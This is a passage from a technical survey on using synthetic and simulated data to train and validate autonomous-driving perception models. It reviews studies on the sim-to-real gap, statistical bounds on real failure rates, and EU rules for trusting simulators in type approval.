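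Researchers could test this argument by taking matched pairs on which a model's outputs agree and dividing them by whether their decisive-feature maps are similar or different. They would then compare the model's outputs on real and simulated versions of the same places under a new condition, such as night. If the argument is right, the outputs should disagree more often in the group with different maps. None of the three Warwick papers reports such a test.

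Much of the material could come from the DrivIng recordings, which cover the same route by day and at night, and from their simulated twin. Pedestrians and traffic differ between drives, but lane lines and drivable area mostly stay the same, and two of the three Warwick models predict those. If disagreement rose to 20% in one group and 10% in the other, about 200 separate locations in each would usually be enough to detect the difference. Neighbouring video frames would not count as separate locations. If night-time results were equally good in both groups, developers would have little reason to compute the maps and could record more matched scenes instead.

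## Perception models trained on synthetic images

Developers also use synthetic images to train perception models, and three claims about the benefits are easy to confuse. The strongest is that synthetic images can replace real ones. A more cautious claim is that adding them to real images improves a model. The narrowest is that they help with classes and conditions that real recordings rarely contain. Each claim needs different evidence, and only the second has much evidence behind it.

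### Synthetic images instead of real ones

Early successes used images from video games. Richter, Vineet and colleagues (2016) reported in *Playing for Data* that a segmentation model trained on game images and a third of CamVid, a small set of real street images, did better than one trained on all of CamVid. In *Driving in the Matrix*, Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues (2017) trained a car detector on game images alone. When tested on real images from KITTI, it beat the same detector trained on real images from Cityscapes. However, Cityscapes and KITTI were recorded with different cameras, so the synthetic data was not compared with real data from the same source as the test images.

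Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026), in *WorkIng*, made a fuller comparison. They recorded 32 kilometres of driving through a German motorway construction site, by day and at night, and built simulated work zones in CARLA. They also used the real DrivIng recordings, which come from ordinary roads. The table shows the mAP of three detectors on held-out parts of the construction-site recordings, with the daytime score first and the night score second. (This benchmark matches detections to objects by the distance between their centres, not by IoU.)

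| Training data | Lidar | Cameras | Lidar and cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real construction site | 76%, 78% | 37%, 33% | 75%, 78% |
| Real ordinary roads | 45%, 45% | 11%, 7% | 8%, 24% |
| Simulated work zones | 13%, 25% | 1%, 0% | 14%, 19% |
| Both real datasets | 78%, 83% | 37%, 40% | 79%, 82% |
| Both real datasets and simulated work zones | 79%, 86% | 41%, 44% | 83%, 88% |

When trained only on simulated data, the camera detector found almost nothing, and the lidar and combined detectors did badly. The top row overstates the benefit of real data because its training and test images come from the same drives through one corridor 6–7 kilometres long. When trained on real recordings from other roads, the lidar detector reached only 45%. In daylight, those recordings helped the combined detector even less than the simulated data did.

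Tan, B N and Chakravarthi (2025), in *How Real is CARLA's Dynamic Vision Sensor?*, varied the share of real data in smaller steps. They studied event cameras, which report changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole images. Their seven training sets each contained about 2,300 seconds of traffic, seen from fixed cameras at junctions. The first set was entirely simulated, and each later set replaced another seventh of the data with real recordings. On a test set with day and night scenes, mAP rose at every step, from 4.3% with no real training data to 15.7% with 86%. The rise was roughly linear, averaging 1.9 points per step.

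One likely reason is that CARLA calculates events by comparing successive frames, whereas the pixels of a real event camera react independently and within microseconds. Because real recordings replaced simulated ones, the experiment can't show whether adding simulated data to real data would help. No run used only real data. The paper also describes the test set as fully real in one place and 47% simulated in another.

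The best recent case for replacing real training images with synthetic ones comes from *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, in which a network turns simulated scenes into realistic images. One camera detector reached 48.8% mAP in a target region after training on real images from that region, and 40.0% after training on real images from other regions. Trained only on synthetic images, it reached 45.5% when they included scenes from a digital twin of the target region and 29.4% when they did not. A second detector scored slightly lower with the best synthetic set (49.1%) than with real images from other regions (50.6%).

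These results suggest that training a perception model on synthetic images of the place where it will be used can work about as well as training it on real images from somewhere else. They don't show that developers can do without real data, because the generator learned to make images look realistic from real recordings paired with simulated copies.

### Synthetic images added to real ones

Xie and colleagues improved all three of their detectors by 1 to 6 points by adding simulated work zones to the two real datasets. The lidar detector, which already did well, gained the least. The team used only an eighth of its simulated frames but kept some from every scenario. It did not test adding the same number of real frames instead, so part of the improvement may come from having more data of any kind.

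The team found a similar benefit when models outlined signs, cones and other equipment in photographs of American work zones. One model scored 5.7% after training only on simulated images, 38.0% after training only on real ones and 43.2% after training on both. But its score for large objects fell from 51.3% to 47.5% when simulated images were added to the real ones, and a second model showed the same pattern. Large objects in an image are often close to the car, so a developer should check that loss before relying on the higher average.

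Adding more synthetic images doesn't always improve a detector. *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes* (2026) compared 13 detectors trained on real images alone, with half as many synthetic images added, and with an equal number added. The detectors performed best with half as many, and the paper attributes the decline beyond that to differences between the real and synthetic images. The best ratio probably depends on the simulator and on how many real images the developer has, so half as many may not be best for other projects.

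Synthetic images can also compensate for a lack of real images from the target region. In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, the first detector scored 51.0% when trained on synthetic images and real images from other regions, slightly more than when trained on real images from the target region. The second detector scored almost the same with either training set, at 55.8% with the combination and 55.2% with the target region's real images.

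### Rare classes and conditions

The claim about rare cases is harder to test because the construction-site recordings contain few real examples. The daytime recordings contain only two cyclists, with 193 labelled boxes, and the night recordings contain two pedestrians, with 39. The simulator supplied about 35,000 boxes for cyclists and 17,000 for pedestrians, which could well help a detector. But Xie and colleagues had to leave pedestrians out of the night-time evaluation because there were too few real ones, so the improvement at night does not show whether the detectors became better at finding pedestrians in the dark.

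Average scores can hide the effect of synthetic training images on rare conditions. Suppose that 1% of pedestrians appear in heavy rain at night and that a detector misses 20% of them, compared with 2% of all others. Its overall miss rate is 2.18%. If synthetic training images halve the misses in heavy rain at night, the overall rate falls only to 2.08%, a difference that random variation in a test could easily hide. To measure the improvement, the developer needs a separate test set of real images taken in heavy rain at night.

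Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues (2025), in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, propose a way to organise such repairs. Three of the team work at Bosch. They divide the ODD into combinations of conditions *o*, such as rain at dusk with a pedestrian 40 metres away, and accept a model's performance *s* in each combination only if

$$P(s \ge \tau \mid o) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

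Here τ is the required performance and 1 − α is the required confidence. If the condition fails because there are too few test images for a reliable estimate, the developer has a data gap and needs more tests. If there are enough images and the model performs poorly, the developer has confirmed a weakness. The developer then generates training images for that combination, retrains the model and tests it again.

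The distinction is useful because more training images won't fix a shortage of evidence. But the paper presents a concept without an experiment, so it doesn't show that the repairs work on real roads. Its loop also uses the same generation pipeline to find a weakness and to produce the images that correct it. If the generator draws rain as regular white streaks, a model can learn to ignore white streaks and pass the next synthetic test but still fail in real rain. Testing the model on real rain images would expose this failure.

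### Randomisation, adaptation and fine-tuning

*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) treats the difference between synthetic and real images as domain shift, in which the data a model is used on has a different distribution from its training data. Developers commonly respond in three ways.

Domain randomisation varies the colours, textures, lighting and other properties of synthetic images so widely that the model can't rely on any particular version of them. Real images should then look like one more variation. This assumes the developer has varied every property that could mislead the model, because anything constant, such as a steady traffic light, can still become a shortcut. *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) applied random changes of this kind while training a translator that makes simulated images look as if they came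 from a miniature car's camera. In the simulator, the translator cut the average route-following error of a driving model trained on real images from 28.0 to 13.1 centimetres, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the randomisation.

Domain adaptation makes synthetic and real data more alike, usually using unlabelled real images. A developer can translate the images or train the model so that its internal features can't be used to tell which kind of image it received. Both approaches rely on the two datasets having similar content in similar proportions. A mismatch can make a translator delete pedestrians, as described earlier, or distort the internal features that identify them. A developer can also adapt the simulator. Hagn and a colleague adjusted simulated lens and exposure effects to bring synthetic images closer to a real dataset, which improved a segmentation model's performance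 across the two datasets by more than 7%. They measured closeness with a form of the Wasserstein distance, which predicted performance on the real dataset better than FID did.

Fine-tuning continues the training of a synthetically trained model on a smaller set of labelled real images. It assumes that the model has already learned something useful and that the real images can correct the rest. *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes* cites an analysis that supports this. The early layers of detectors trained on synthetic data produced features much like those of detectors trained on real data, but the layers that make the final detections differed considerably. Rare conditions are again a problem. If all the real images show dry roads in daylight, fine-tuning can't correct what the model learned about rain at night and may erase some of it.

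### Passing a test in the simulator that supplied the training images

Xie and colleagues trained their lidar detector in three CARLA towns and tested it in a fourth, where it scored 97%. On the real construction site, a detector of the same design, also trained in CARLA, scored 13% by day and 25% at night. The fourth town had new streets, but CARLA computed the lidar points there in the same way as in the training towns. If every simulated car has a complete set of points on its windows, for example, a detector can learn to rely on them, and this will still work in the fourth town. The drop can't all be due to such artefacts, since the real roads, traffic and vehicles were different too.

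Partly synthetic test sets can also mislead a developer who is choosing between models. Tan and colleagues used a validation set that was about half simulated. The model with the most real training data did worst on this set, with 12.2%, but best on the test recordings. Its poor validation result may have had other causes, but a developer who relied on it would have discarded the best model.

The independence premise therefore requires more than keeping test images out of the training set. The SMIRK safety case is useful for examining this because Borg and colleagues published both the argument and the data.

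### How SMIRK's data were made

SMIRK's ODD is narrow even for a demonstrator. Besides the limits on speed, traffic and weather described earlier, it includes only asphalt roads with clear markings and gravel shoulders, surrounded by open green fields. The sensors are clean and the car's headlights are off. The pedestrian either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

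The team wrote about 20 data requirements under Hawkins's four headings. For relevance, every image had to show a road within the ODD from the car's viewpoint. For completeness, the images had to include pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres, from every angle at which the camera could see an upright person, and hidden to different degrees. The balance requirements covered age and sex. For accuracy, each bounding box had to contain the whole person and be no more than 10% larger than necessary in either dimension.

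The simulator limited how the team could interpret these requirements. To decide who walks on country roads, the team used the simulator's catalogue of figures rather than traffic observations or accident statistics. All the road workers in the catalogue were men, and all the children were boys. The team chose eight figures and moved each through 616 scripted scenarios, for 4,928 in total. A further 100 scenarios showed a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crossing the road. The car stood still in all of them, and little changed in the background except the clouds.

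The training data contained three adult figures and the cylinder. The final verification set contained a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, cubes and pyramids, which were meant to make it independent of the training data. The detector found most of the new figures. The complete system missed only 0.6% of the children within 80 metres, although no child had appeared in training.

### What SMIRK's results show

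The overall results met the team's requirements, but the complete system did worse on some groups of pedestrians. It missed 22% of those who touched the edge of the image, such as people just entering the camera's view. It also missed 24% of children more than 80 metres away, although that distance is outside the range of the requirements.

The second network, which rejects input unlike the training data, added 2,762 misses over all distances for the three pedestrian models used in verification. Of these, 2,546 were of the construction worker, 203 of the child and 13 of the businesswoman. The worker presumably looked least like the three adults in the training data. So the network nearly eliminated false detections partly by rejecting a real class of pedestrian. SMIRK still met its limit on misses, but a real road would have far more than one kind of unfamiliar clothing.

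The team also tested the whole braking system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians. SMIRK braked in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and braking slowed the car only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second before impact. In 13 scenarios with simple shapes, SMIRK never braked. The results held when the team randomly varied the numerical settings by up to 10%.

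Those 13 scenarios are weak evidence that the system avoids false braking in general. Borg and colleagues found that the detector needed images of cylinders in its training data to tell people from simple shapes. Even with those images, pyramids made up about half of the false detections within 80 metres in the verification set, before the second network filtered the detector's output. The rest were mostly children whose predicted boxes overlapped too little with the labels. A detector can do well in a world of empty fields with a single object by finding whatever stands out from the road. That would be risky on a street with bollards and shrubs, which Chen and Kuo's lidar detectors often mistook for pedestrians.

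The team also simplified the radar simulation by giving all pedestrians one radar signature and all shapes another, and acknowledges that more elaborate signatures might have changed the system results. It says that it has not systematically analysed how the safety case would carry over to a real vehicle, and recommends comparisons with physical tests and other simulators.

The safety case provides fairly strong evidence that, within its simulator, SMIRK meets its stated requirements for the tested figures, shapes and movements, and independent engineers checked the detector on images not used in its development. Even such a small ODD required extensive documentation. The case doesn't estimate how often SMIRK would miss a person on a real country road, even in fine weather, because nobody tested it on real images.

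### The same tests in two simulators

Before building SMIRK, some of its developers examined how much test results depend on the simulator. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested PeVi, an industrial system that warns drivers about pedestrians, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. SMIRK later used Pro-SiVIC and followed PeVi's design.

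The team built nearly the same simple scene in both simulators, with a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right. A search algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed to bring the car and pedestrian as close together as possible. It produced 400 collisions or near misses in each simulator. The team counted a collision or near miss as a safety violation if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. They then ran each set of scenarios in the other simulator.

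| Where the search found the scenarios | Safety violations found | Also violations in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) |

Some of the disagreements came from differences in motion rather than perception. In 106 of the 151 PreScan violations that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, the car and pedestrian moved differently, so there was no longer a near miss. In the other 45, the situation was still dangerous, but PeVi detected the pedestrian.

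PeVi detected the pedestrian in 171 of the dangerous PreScan scenarios. In Pro-SiVIC, it missed the pedestrian in 38 of these, or 22%. This change is more worrying for a safety claim than the opposite one, because a developer who had used only PreScan would have counted all 38 as successes. All 164 scenarios with a detection in Pro-SiVIC remained free of violations in PreScan.

The conditions under which PeVi failed also differed between simulators, except that it consistently did badly when the car drove faster than about 72 km/h. The scenes differed in small ways, such as the pedestrian's clothing and running style, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences from those of the sensor models. However, clothing and running style vary much more on real roads. Borg and colleagues recommend using several simulators and argue that if a system's performance doesn't carry over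 to a second simulator, the system can't be expected to perform equally well in the real world.

*Two is Better Than One* (2023) supports the recommendation for lane keeping. It combined results from two general-purpose simulators, giving priority to failures that occurred in both. The combined results predicted failures on a digital twin better than either simulator did alone. However, the digital twin was itself a simulation, and agreement between two simulators is not evidence about conditions that neither models, such as spray from lorries.

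### Do the standards allow synthetic training data?

The provisions of ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 discussed earlier do not forbid training on synthetic images. The ISO/PAS 8800 dataset rules apply to synthetic images as they do to recordings, so the developer has to justify the images' relevance, labels, balance and completeness. In practice, the developer would also need to explain why the chosen mixture of real and synthetic data suits the ODD.

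Real test data can support a safety claim about a detector whatever images it was trained on, because the detector is fixed once training ends. If testers sample 3,000 real pedestrians independently from the operational design domain and the detector finds 2,970 of them, the estimated miss rate is 1%, regardless of where the training images came from. Poor training images will usually produce a poor detector, but a suitable test on real data will reveal that.

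A team must not use the test set to choose its model. Suppose the team tries 20 mixtures of real and synthetic training data, and all 20 detectors have a true miss rate of 2%. If their errors are unrelated and the team tests each on 1,000 pedestrians, the best will typically appear to miss only about 1.2%. The team should therefore choose the mixture using one set of real images and report the result on another, preferably from different roads.

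This argument can't be made without real test images, so where none exist, the origin of the training data matters again. If a developer has trained a detector on simulated spray and can test it only on simulated spray, they must argue that it learned to detect objects in real spray, not just in that simulator's version of it.

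## From simulated test results to real failure rates

A developer who can test only on simulated spray relies on the assumption that results on synthetic data bound the failure rate on the road (the transfer premise). Researchers can check this premise only where real data exist, by running the same tests on both real and synthetic data.

### The same street, real and simulated

In *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition* (2024), Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested how well a small and a large version of the YOLOv8 detector, both trained on real photographs, detected vehicles. The first dataset consisted of five KITTI scenes and their frame-by-frame copies in Virtual KITTI 2. The team counted a detection as correct if its IoU was at least 0.25. The results below are for the larger detector.

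| KITTI scene | AP, real | AP, simulated | Vehicles missed, real | Vehicles missed, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded urban area | 0.75 | 0.63 | 12% | 32% |
| Urban road with a busy junction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 33% | 33% |
| Busy junction, camera mostly still | 0.63 | 0.66 | 21% | 20% |
| Forest road | 0.86 | 0.88 | 8% | 6% |
| Motorway | 0.65 | 0.60 | 21% | 33% |

The easiest and the hardest scene are the same in the real images and the copies, and three of the five scores nearly agree. Much of the disagreement in the crowded scene probably comes from the labels. The simulator labelled 5,327 vehicles there and the human annotators only 2,898, because the simulator also labels cars that are almost completely hidden. Cars that a person could hardly see therefore count as misses when the detector doesn't find them. The detector produced about 10,300 false detections on the real images,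 compared with 3,800 on the copies, but some of those on the real images were actual cars that nobody had labelled.

For the second dataset, the team filmed a junction in Eindhoven with a fixed camera and rebuilt the junction in a game engine, placing vehicles at random along the lanes. The scores are again from the larger detector.

| Condition | AP, real | AP, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 0.79 | 0.73 |
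| Day, rain | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Night, dry | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Night, rain | 0.61 | 0.59 |

On a rainy night, the detector's scores on real and simulated images almost match, but for different reasons. In the real images, darkness alone lowered the score by 0.03, and rain at night lowered it by another 0.15. In the simulated images, darkness lowered it by 0.17 and rain made no difference. A developer with only the simulator would have tried to improve performance in the dark and ruled out rain as a problem. The real data are limited, with 60 labelled frames for each condition, all from one 15-minute video, and about 200 vehicles in each night set. Even so, the result is a reason not to trust a simulator in a new condition just because one overall score was right.

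### When the model drives

Tests on fixed images leave out what happens after the model makes a decision. In a closed-loop test, each output moves the car, which changes the next image. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compares the two kinds of test for three networks that steer a car directly from camera images.

The researchers first checked whether simulated images could stand in for real ones. They matched each of 92 simulated drives with a stretch of real recording that had similar steering. For two of the three networks, the average steering errors on real and simulated images differed by less than 2.5 degrees in about 96% of the pairs. For the third, this held in only 66% of the pairs, and in all the others the error was larger on the simulated images.

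A tolerance of 2.5 degrees is large, though. If the front wheels of a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase point half a degree too far to one side, the car is about 1.5 metres off its path after 30 metres. Ul Haq and colleagues counted 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane as a safety violation. When they let the networks drive in the simulator, small errors added up, and many violations occurred in scenarios where the errors on fixed images had been small. Large errors on fixed images always led to severe violations. The team also looked for conditions in which testing on fixed images would be enough, but found none in which the two tests agreed with a probability above 71%. Both tests in this second comparison used simulated images, so the disagreement comes from letting the networks drive and would exist even with a perfect camera model.

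Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, compared physical and simulated driving, using 1:16-scale model cars on an 11-metre track and a simulated copy of it. They disturbed the camera images of three lane-keeping networks with 19 effects, such as blur, noise and artificial fog, at five strengths each, for a total of 285 laps in the simulator and 285 on the physical track. The car left the track in similar numbers of laps, 197 simulated and 206 physical, but it could not get back onto the track in 152 simulated laps and 191 physical ones. Changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation were much more harmful on the physical track, where only 7 of 45 laps went well, compared with 18 of 45 in the simulator.

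Adversarial images, which contain a pattern computed to mislead the network, had the opposite result. They caused failures in 32 of 36 simulated laps but only 22 of 36 physical ones. Stocco and colleagues think that noise in real images weakens such patterns. They trained separate copies of each network for the simulated and physical tests, so some of these differences may come from the networks rather than the tests. The fog and rain were image filters in both settings, so the study does not show how failures in real weather would transfer.

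In a more recent experiment, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, kept the models fixed and staged the same two events as a generated video, a CARLA simulation and a run on a closed proving ground. The events were a vehicle cutting in and a pedestrian or cyclist crossing. Three models watched the videos, described the danger and planned a path, but did not control the car. On the team's overall score, the models did best in simulation for the cut-in and on the proving-ground video for the crossing, so neither was consistently easier.

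For a safety test, the more informative result is whether a model planned to brake and kept to that plan. Six combinations of model and event can be compared between simulation and the proving ground. Three passed only on the proving ground, one passed only in simulation, and two failed in both. Six cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but they include a failure that averages would hide. This simulation was the harsher test overall, with one pass against three, yet the model that passed in it did not brake in the physical version of the scene.

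### False confidence and false alarms

Few studies compare results in this way. In their October 2026 mapping, Lambertenghi and colleagues examined 235 studies on the reality gap in tests of driving systems and sorted the measurements into four families: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies report measurements from more than one family, nine from at least three, and three from all four. A study limited to one family might show that simulated images look more realistic, or that the car follows a similar path, but it cannot connect the two findings. The 61 studies may not connect them either, since a study can report two measurements without testing whether one affects the other. Only eight studies report how often the system passed its tests or a human had to take over.

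A safety claim needs pass and fail results. If a developer runs each scene once in simulation and once in reality, each scene has four possible outcomes. The letters stand for the share of scenes with each outcome.

| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes in simulation** | Correct pass | False confidence (*c*) |
| **Fails in simulation** | False alarm (*b*) | Correct failure (*a*) |

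False alarms mainly cost money. Suppose 200 of 10,000 simulated scenes fail and 150 of those failures are artefacts of the simulator. If an engineer needs two hours to examine each failure, examining the artefacts takes 300 hours. The team may also retrain a detector unnecessarily. The safety claim still holds, because false alarms make the system look worse than it is.

False passes have no such safeguard, because developers don't investigate scenes that pass. If 50 of the 9,800 passing scenes would have failed on the road, the claim is wrong.

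A developer can make the simulated test stricter so that fewer scenes pass wrongly, but more scenes that would have been fine on the road will then fail. For example, SMIRK's requirements apply to pedestrians within 50 metres, and a team that doubted its simulator could require the same miss rate out to 60 metres. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend stricter criteria where false confidence has more serious consequences than false alarms, provided the developer also reports the extra false alarms.

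### What paired tests can prove

The table leads directly to a bound on the real failure rate. Scenes that fail in reality make up a share *a* + *c*, and scenes that fail in simulation a share *a* + *b*. Therefore

$$p_{\text{real}} = a + c = p_{\text{sim}} - b + c \le p_{\text{sim}} + c.$$

The real failure rate is at most the simulated failure rate plus the rate of false confidence. A developer can estimate the simulated failure rate very precisely by running more simulations, but only real tests can measure the rate of false confidence, because it depends on what happens in reality.

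Suppose the developer runs *n* independent paired tests and finds no scene that passes in simulation and fails in reality. If the true rate of such scenes were *c*, the probability of finding none would be $(1-c)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of *c* at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-c)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Finding one or more cases of false confidence raises the bound.

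| Cases of false confidence found | 300 pairs | 3,000 pairs | 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% | 0.010% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% | 0.016% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.26% | 0.026% |

If the developer has 300 clean pairs, the upper bound on the detector's real failure rate is about 1%, whether the detector passes one million simulated scenes without a failure or ten million.

The 300 pairs include 300 real tests, which would support the same 1% bound without a simulator if none of them failed. The simulated half of each pair helps only when the detector sometimes fails in real tests and the simulator predicts those failures. Suppose the detector fails in 2% of simulated scenes and in 6 of the 300 real ones, and all six also fail in simulation. The real tests alone give an upper bound of just under 4%, while adding the 1% bound on false confidence to the 2% simulated rate gives 3%. The paired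 bound saves no real tests for the claim developers most want to make, that failures are very rare.

The calculation assumes that the developer samples pairs in the same mix of conditions as on real roads. If all 300 come from dry roads and wet nights account for 2% of encounters with pedestrians, the pairs provide no evidence about that 2%. In the worst case, every wet-night scene produces false confidence, and the overall bound rises from 1% to about 3%. Another 300 clean pairs from wet nights would bring the bound back to about 1%, at a somewhat lower joint confidence. The simulated scenes used for the first term must also match the mix of conditions on real roads.

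The pairs must also be independent. A pedestrian in view for three seconds appears in 90 frames at 30 frames per second, but those frames are one encounter and should count as one pair.

A subtler bias arises when engineers rebuild recorded scenes in the simulator and drop those they cannot rebuild. If the simulator has no model of spray, the comparison leaves out the recordings with spray, where simulation and reality would be most likely to differ.

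One advantage of testing perception is that a new version of the detector can run on the old recordings and their simulated copies without anyone driving again. This works as long as nobody has used those pairs to tune the detector or the simulator.

### Combining many simulated tests with few real ones

A simulator is more useful for estimating average performance than for putting an upper bound on rare failures. The usual technique uses a control variate, an extra quantity that is easy to measure and tends to rise and fall with the quantity of interest.

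For example, a detector misses 6% of pedestrians in 500 real scenes, 4% in simulated copies of those scenes, and 5% in 100,000 further simulated scenes. The higher miss rate in the larger simulated set suggests that the 500 scenes were slightly easier than average, so the developer adds the difference of one percentage point to the real estimate, raising it to 7%. The simulator underestimates the miss rate, but this error affects both simulated figures and cancels out.

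Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, developed this approach for driving systems at NVIDIA. Their estimator is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(F_i - \beta G_i\right) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j.$$

Here $F_i$ is the real result for scene *i*, $G_i$ is the simulated result for the same scene, and $G'_j$ are the results of *k* further simulated scenes. The weight β sets how much the simulator counts. In the pedestrian example it was 1, and at 0 the developer ignores the simulator. With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

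$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right),$$

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results across scenes. When simulated tests are plentiful, *k*/(*k* + *n*) is close to 1, and the variance shrinks by the factor 1 − ρ². The number of real tests for a given precision shrinks by the same factor. At a correlation of 0.9, 190 real tests do the work of 1,000, a saving of about four fifths. At 0.5 the developer still needs 750.

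Luo and colleagues describe a related idea, prediction-powered inference, which uses a model's predicted labels in place of the simulator. A developer could have a large perception model label 100,000 recorded images and have people label 1,000 of them. The average difference between the model's labels and the human labels on those 1,000 images is used to correct the result for the rest. This reduces the cost of labelling, but it needs real images, so it doesn't help with conditions that nobody has recorded.

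How much a developer saves depends on the correlation, and Luo and colleagues report correlations across almost the entire range. The last column shows the saving with unlimited simulated tests.

| Comparison | Result measured | Correlation | Tests saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real driving and its reconstruction, at junctions | Distance to the nearest vehicle | 0.995 | 99% |
| Closed-loop and open-loop simulation, near long vehicles | Average error in position | 0.79 | 62% |
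| Closed-loop and open-loop simulation, at junctions | Whether a collision is less than 1 second away | 0.43 | 18% |
| A real walking robot and its simulation | Error in speed | 0.07 | Under 1% |

In the first row, combining 138 real drives through junctions with 781 additional simulated ones gave an estimate as precise as 807 real drives would have. But the simulator had reconstructed the recorded drives with the same driving software in control, and the distance to the nearest vehicle depends largely on where the other vehicles were. A high correlation is therefore expected for that measure, and it is not evidence that the simulator would reproduce a missed pedestrian. Time to collision is the closest of the four measures to a safety outcome, and its correlation is only 0.43, even though both sides of that comparison were simulated.

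Luo and colleagues can sometimes improve a weak correlation by training a small network to predict the real result from the simulated one and a description of the scene. For the walking robot, this raised the correlation from 0.07 to 0.62, but the training used 50 of the 200 real tests, and the variance fell by only about 6%.

### Why rare failures are the hard case

For tests with only two outcomes, the correlation has a simple meaning. When failures are rare,

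$$\rho^2 \approx \frac{a}{a+c} \times \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The first fraction is the share of real failures that also occur in simulation, and the second is the share of simulated failures that also occur in reality. If a simulator reproduces 80% of the real failures but half of the simulated failures are false alarms, ρ² is 0.4 and the developer saves 40% of the real tests. False alarms make estimates less precise but don't invalidate the upper bound. To reach a correlation of 0.9, both shares must be about 90%. This requires failures to occur in nearly the same individual scenes in simulation as in reality, which is a much stricter condition than a similar failure rate.

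Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 to within half its value, at 95% confidence, takes about 154,000 real tests. With a correlation of 0.9 between simulated and real results, it still takes about 29,000.

The developer must also learn the correlation from the pairs. With 1,000 pairs and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that no real test fails. All the real results are then identical, so their measured variance is zero, the best weight β is zero, and the formula gives a failure rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty. That estimate is worthless, so the developer has to fall back on the bound of 3/*n*. Luo and colleagues say that their method deals with averages and that they leave the extremes to later work. They also assume independent scenes drawn from the intended conditions, but acknowledge that in practice teams collect the interesting ones.

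Importance sampling improves the estimate of the simulated failure rate but doesn't reduce uncertainty about the rate of false confidence. The developer makes dangerous scenes more common in the simulator and gives each one less weight in the result. If sudden braking by the car ahead occurs ten times as often as in normal traffic, each case counts for a tenth as much. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, used this method to estimate accident rates on a simulated motorway 2 to 20 times faster than with ordinary random sampling.

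### Finding failures in simulation and confirming them on real data

These limits do not apply when a developer uses the simulator only to find failures and then checks each one on a test track or against real recordings. If a miss recurs in those checks, it is a real weakness, even if the simulated images were crude.

Several of the transfer studies support this use. Fokkinga and colleagues doubt that simulated data will replace real data soon, and suggest using simulation for stress tests and for deciding where to collect real recordings. Their night scenes show why the real recordings are necessary. The simulated results suggested that darkness was the problem, but real recordings made in the dark, in both wet and dry conditions, would have shown that the problem was darkness combined with rain. Feng and colleagues likewise see physical tests as a way to confirm the results of a broader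 search in simulation.

Some real tests should go to scenes that passed in the simulator, because a developer who retests only the simulated failures will find false alarms but miss false confidence, where a scene passes in the simulator but fails in reality. Stocco and colleagues measured how uncertain the network was about its steering in the simulator. They proposed repeating successful simulated laps on the physical track only when that uncertainty was above the median, and concluded that this could halve the number of physical tests. A cut at the median always removes about half the laps, so the rule's value depends on how few of the skipped laps would fail on the physical track.

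*Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) describes a method that collects failures in simulation, runs a few tests on the real system, and uses both to build a statistical model of the risk in each situation. It then picks further real tests from situations the model rates as low-risk, where a failure would expose an error in the simulator, and updates the model after each test.

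Real tests chosen in this way are good at finding false confidence, but the developer can't use them in the 3/*n* formula because the cases would not occur in those proportions on the road. A team that wants to find false confidence and also use the formula must reserve some of its real tests for a random sample, and must not swap them for cases that look more interesting in simulation.

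## How an approval authority judges a simulator

A manufacturer that wants to use simulated results for type approval must convince the approval authority that the simulator can be trusted. In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets detailed rules for this. It covers fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and cars that park themselves. Approval may rest partly on simulation, but the authority must also conduct or witness physical tests. If the ODD includes pedestrians, one of these tests has a pedestrian dummy cross the lane at 5 km/h.

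### Five properties and a handbook

Part 4 of the regulation's Annex III explains how to assess a simulator's credibility, meaning the documented grounds for trusting it for a stated use. The assessment considers five properties:

- capability: what the simulator can do, and the risks of relying on it
- accuracy: how well it reproduces real data
- correctness: how sound its data and algorithms are
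- usability: what training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose: how well it suits the ODD and the planned tests

An accurate simulator can still fail this assessment, for example if testers run it at rain rates for which nobody has checked it.

The manufacturer presents its evidence in a "simulation handbook" and keeps the handbook up to date for as long as it uses the simulator. It must store every simulator version that produced results for the approval and be able to trace each result to the version and settings used. It must also explain why it considers its simulation staff competent, and the authority may not replace the manufacturer's judgement on this with its own.

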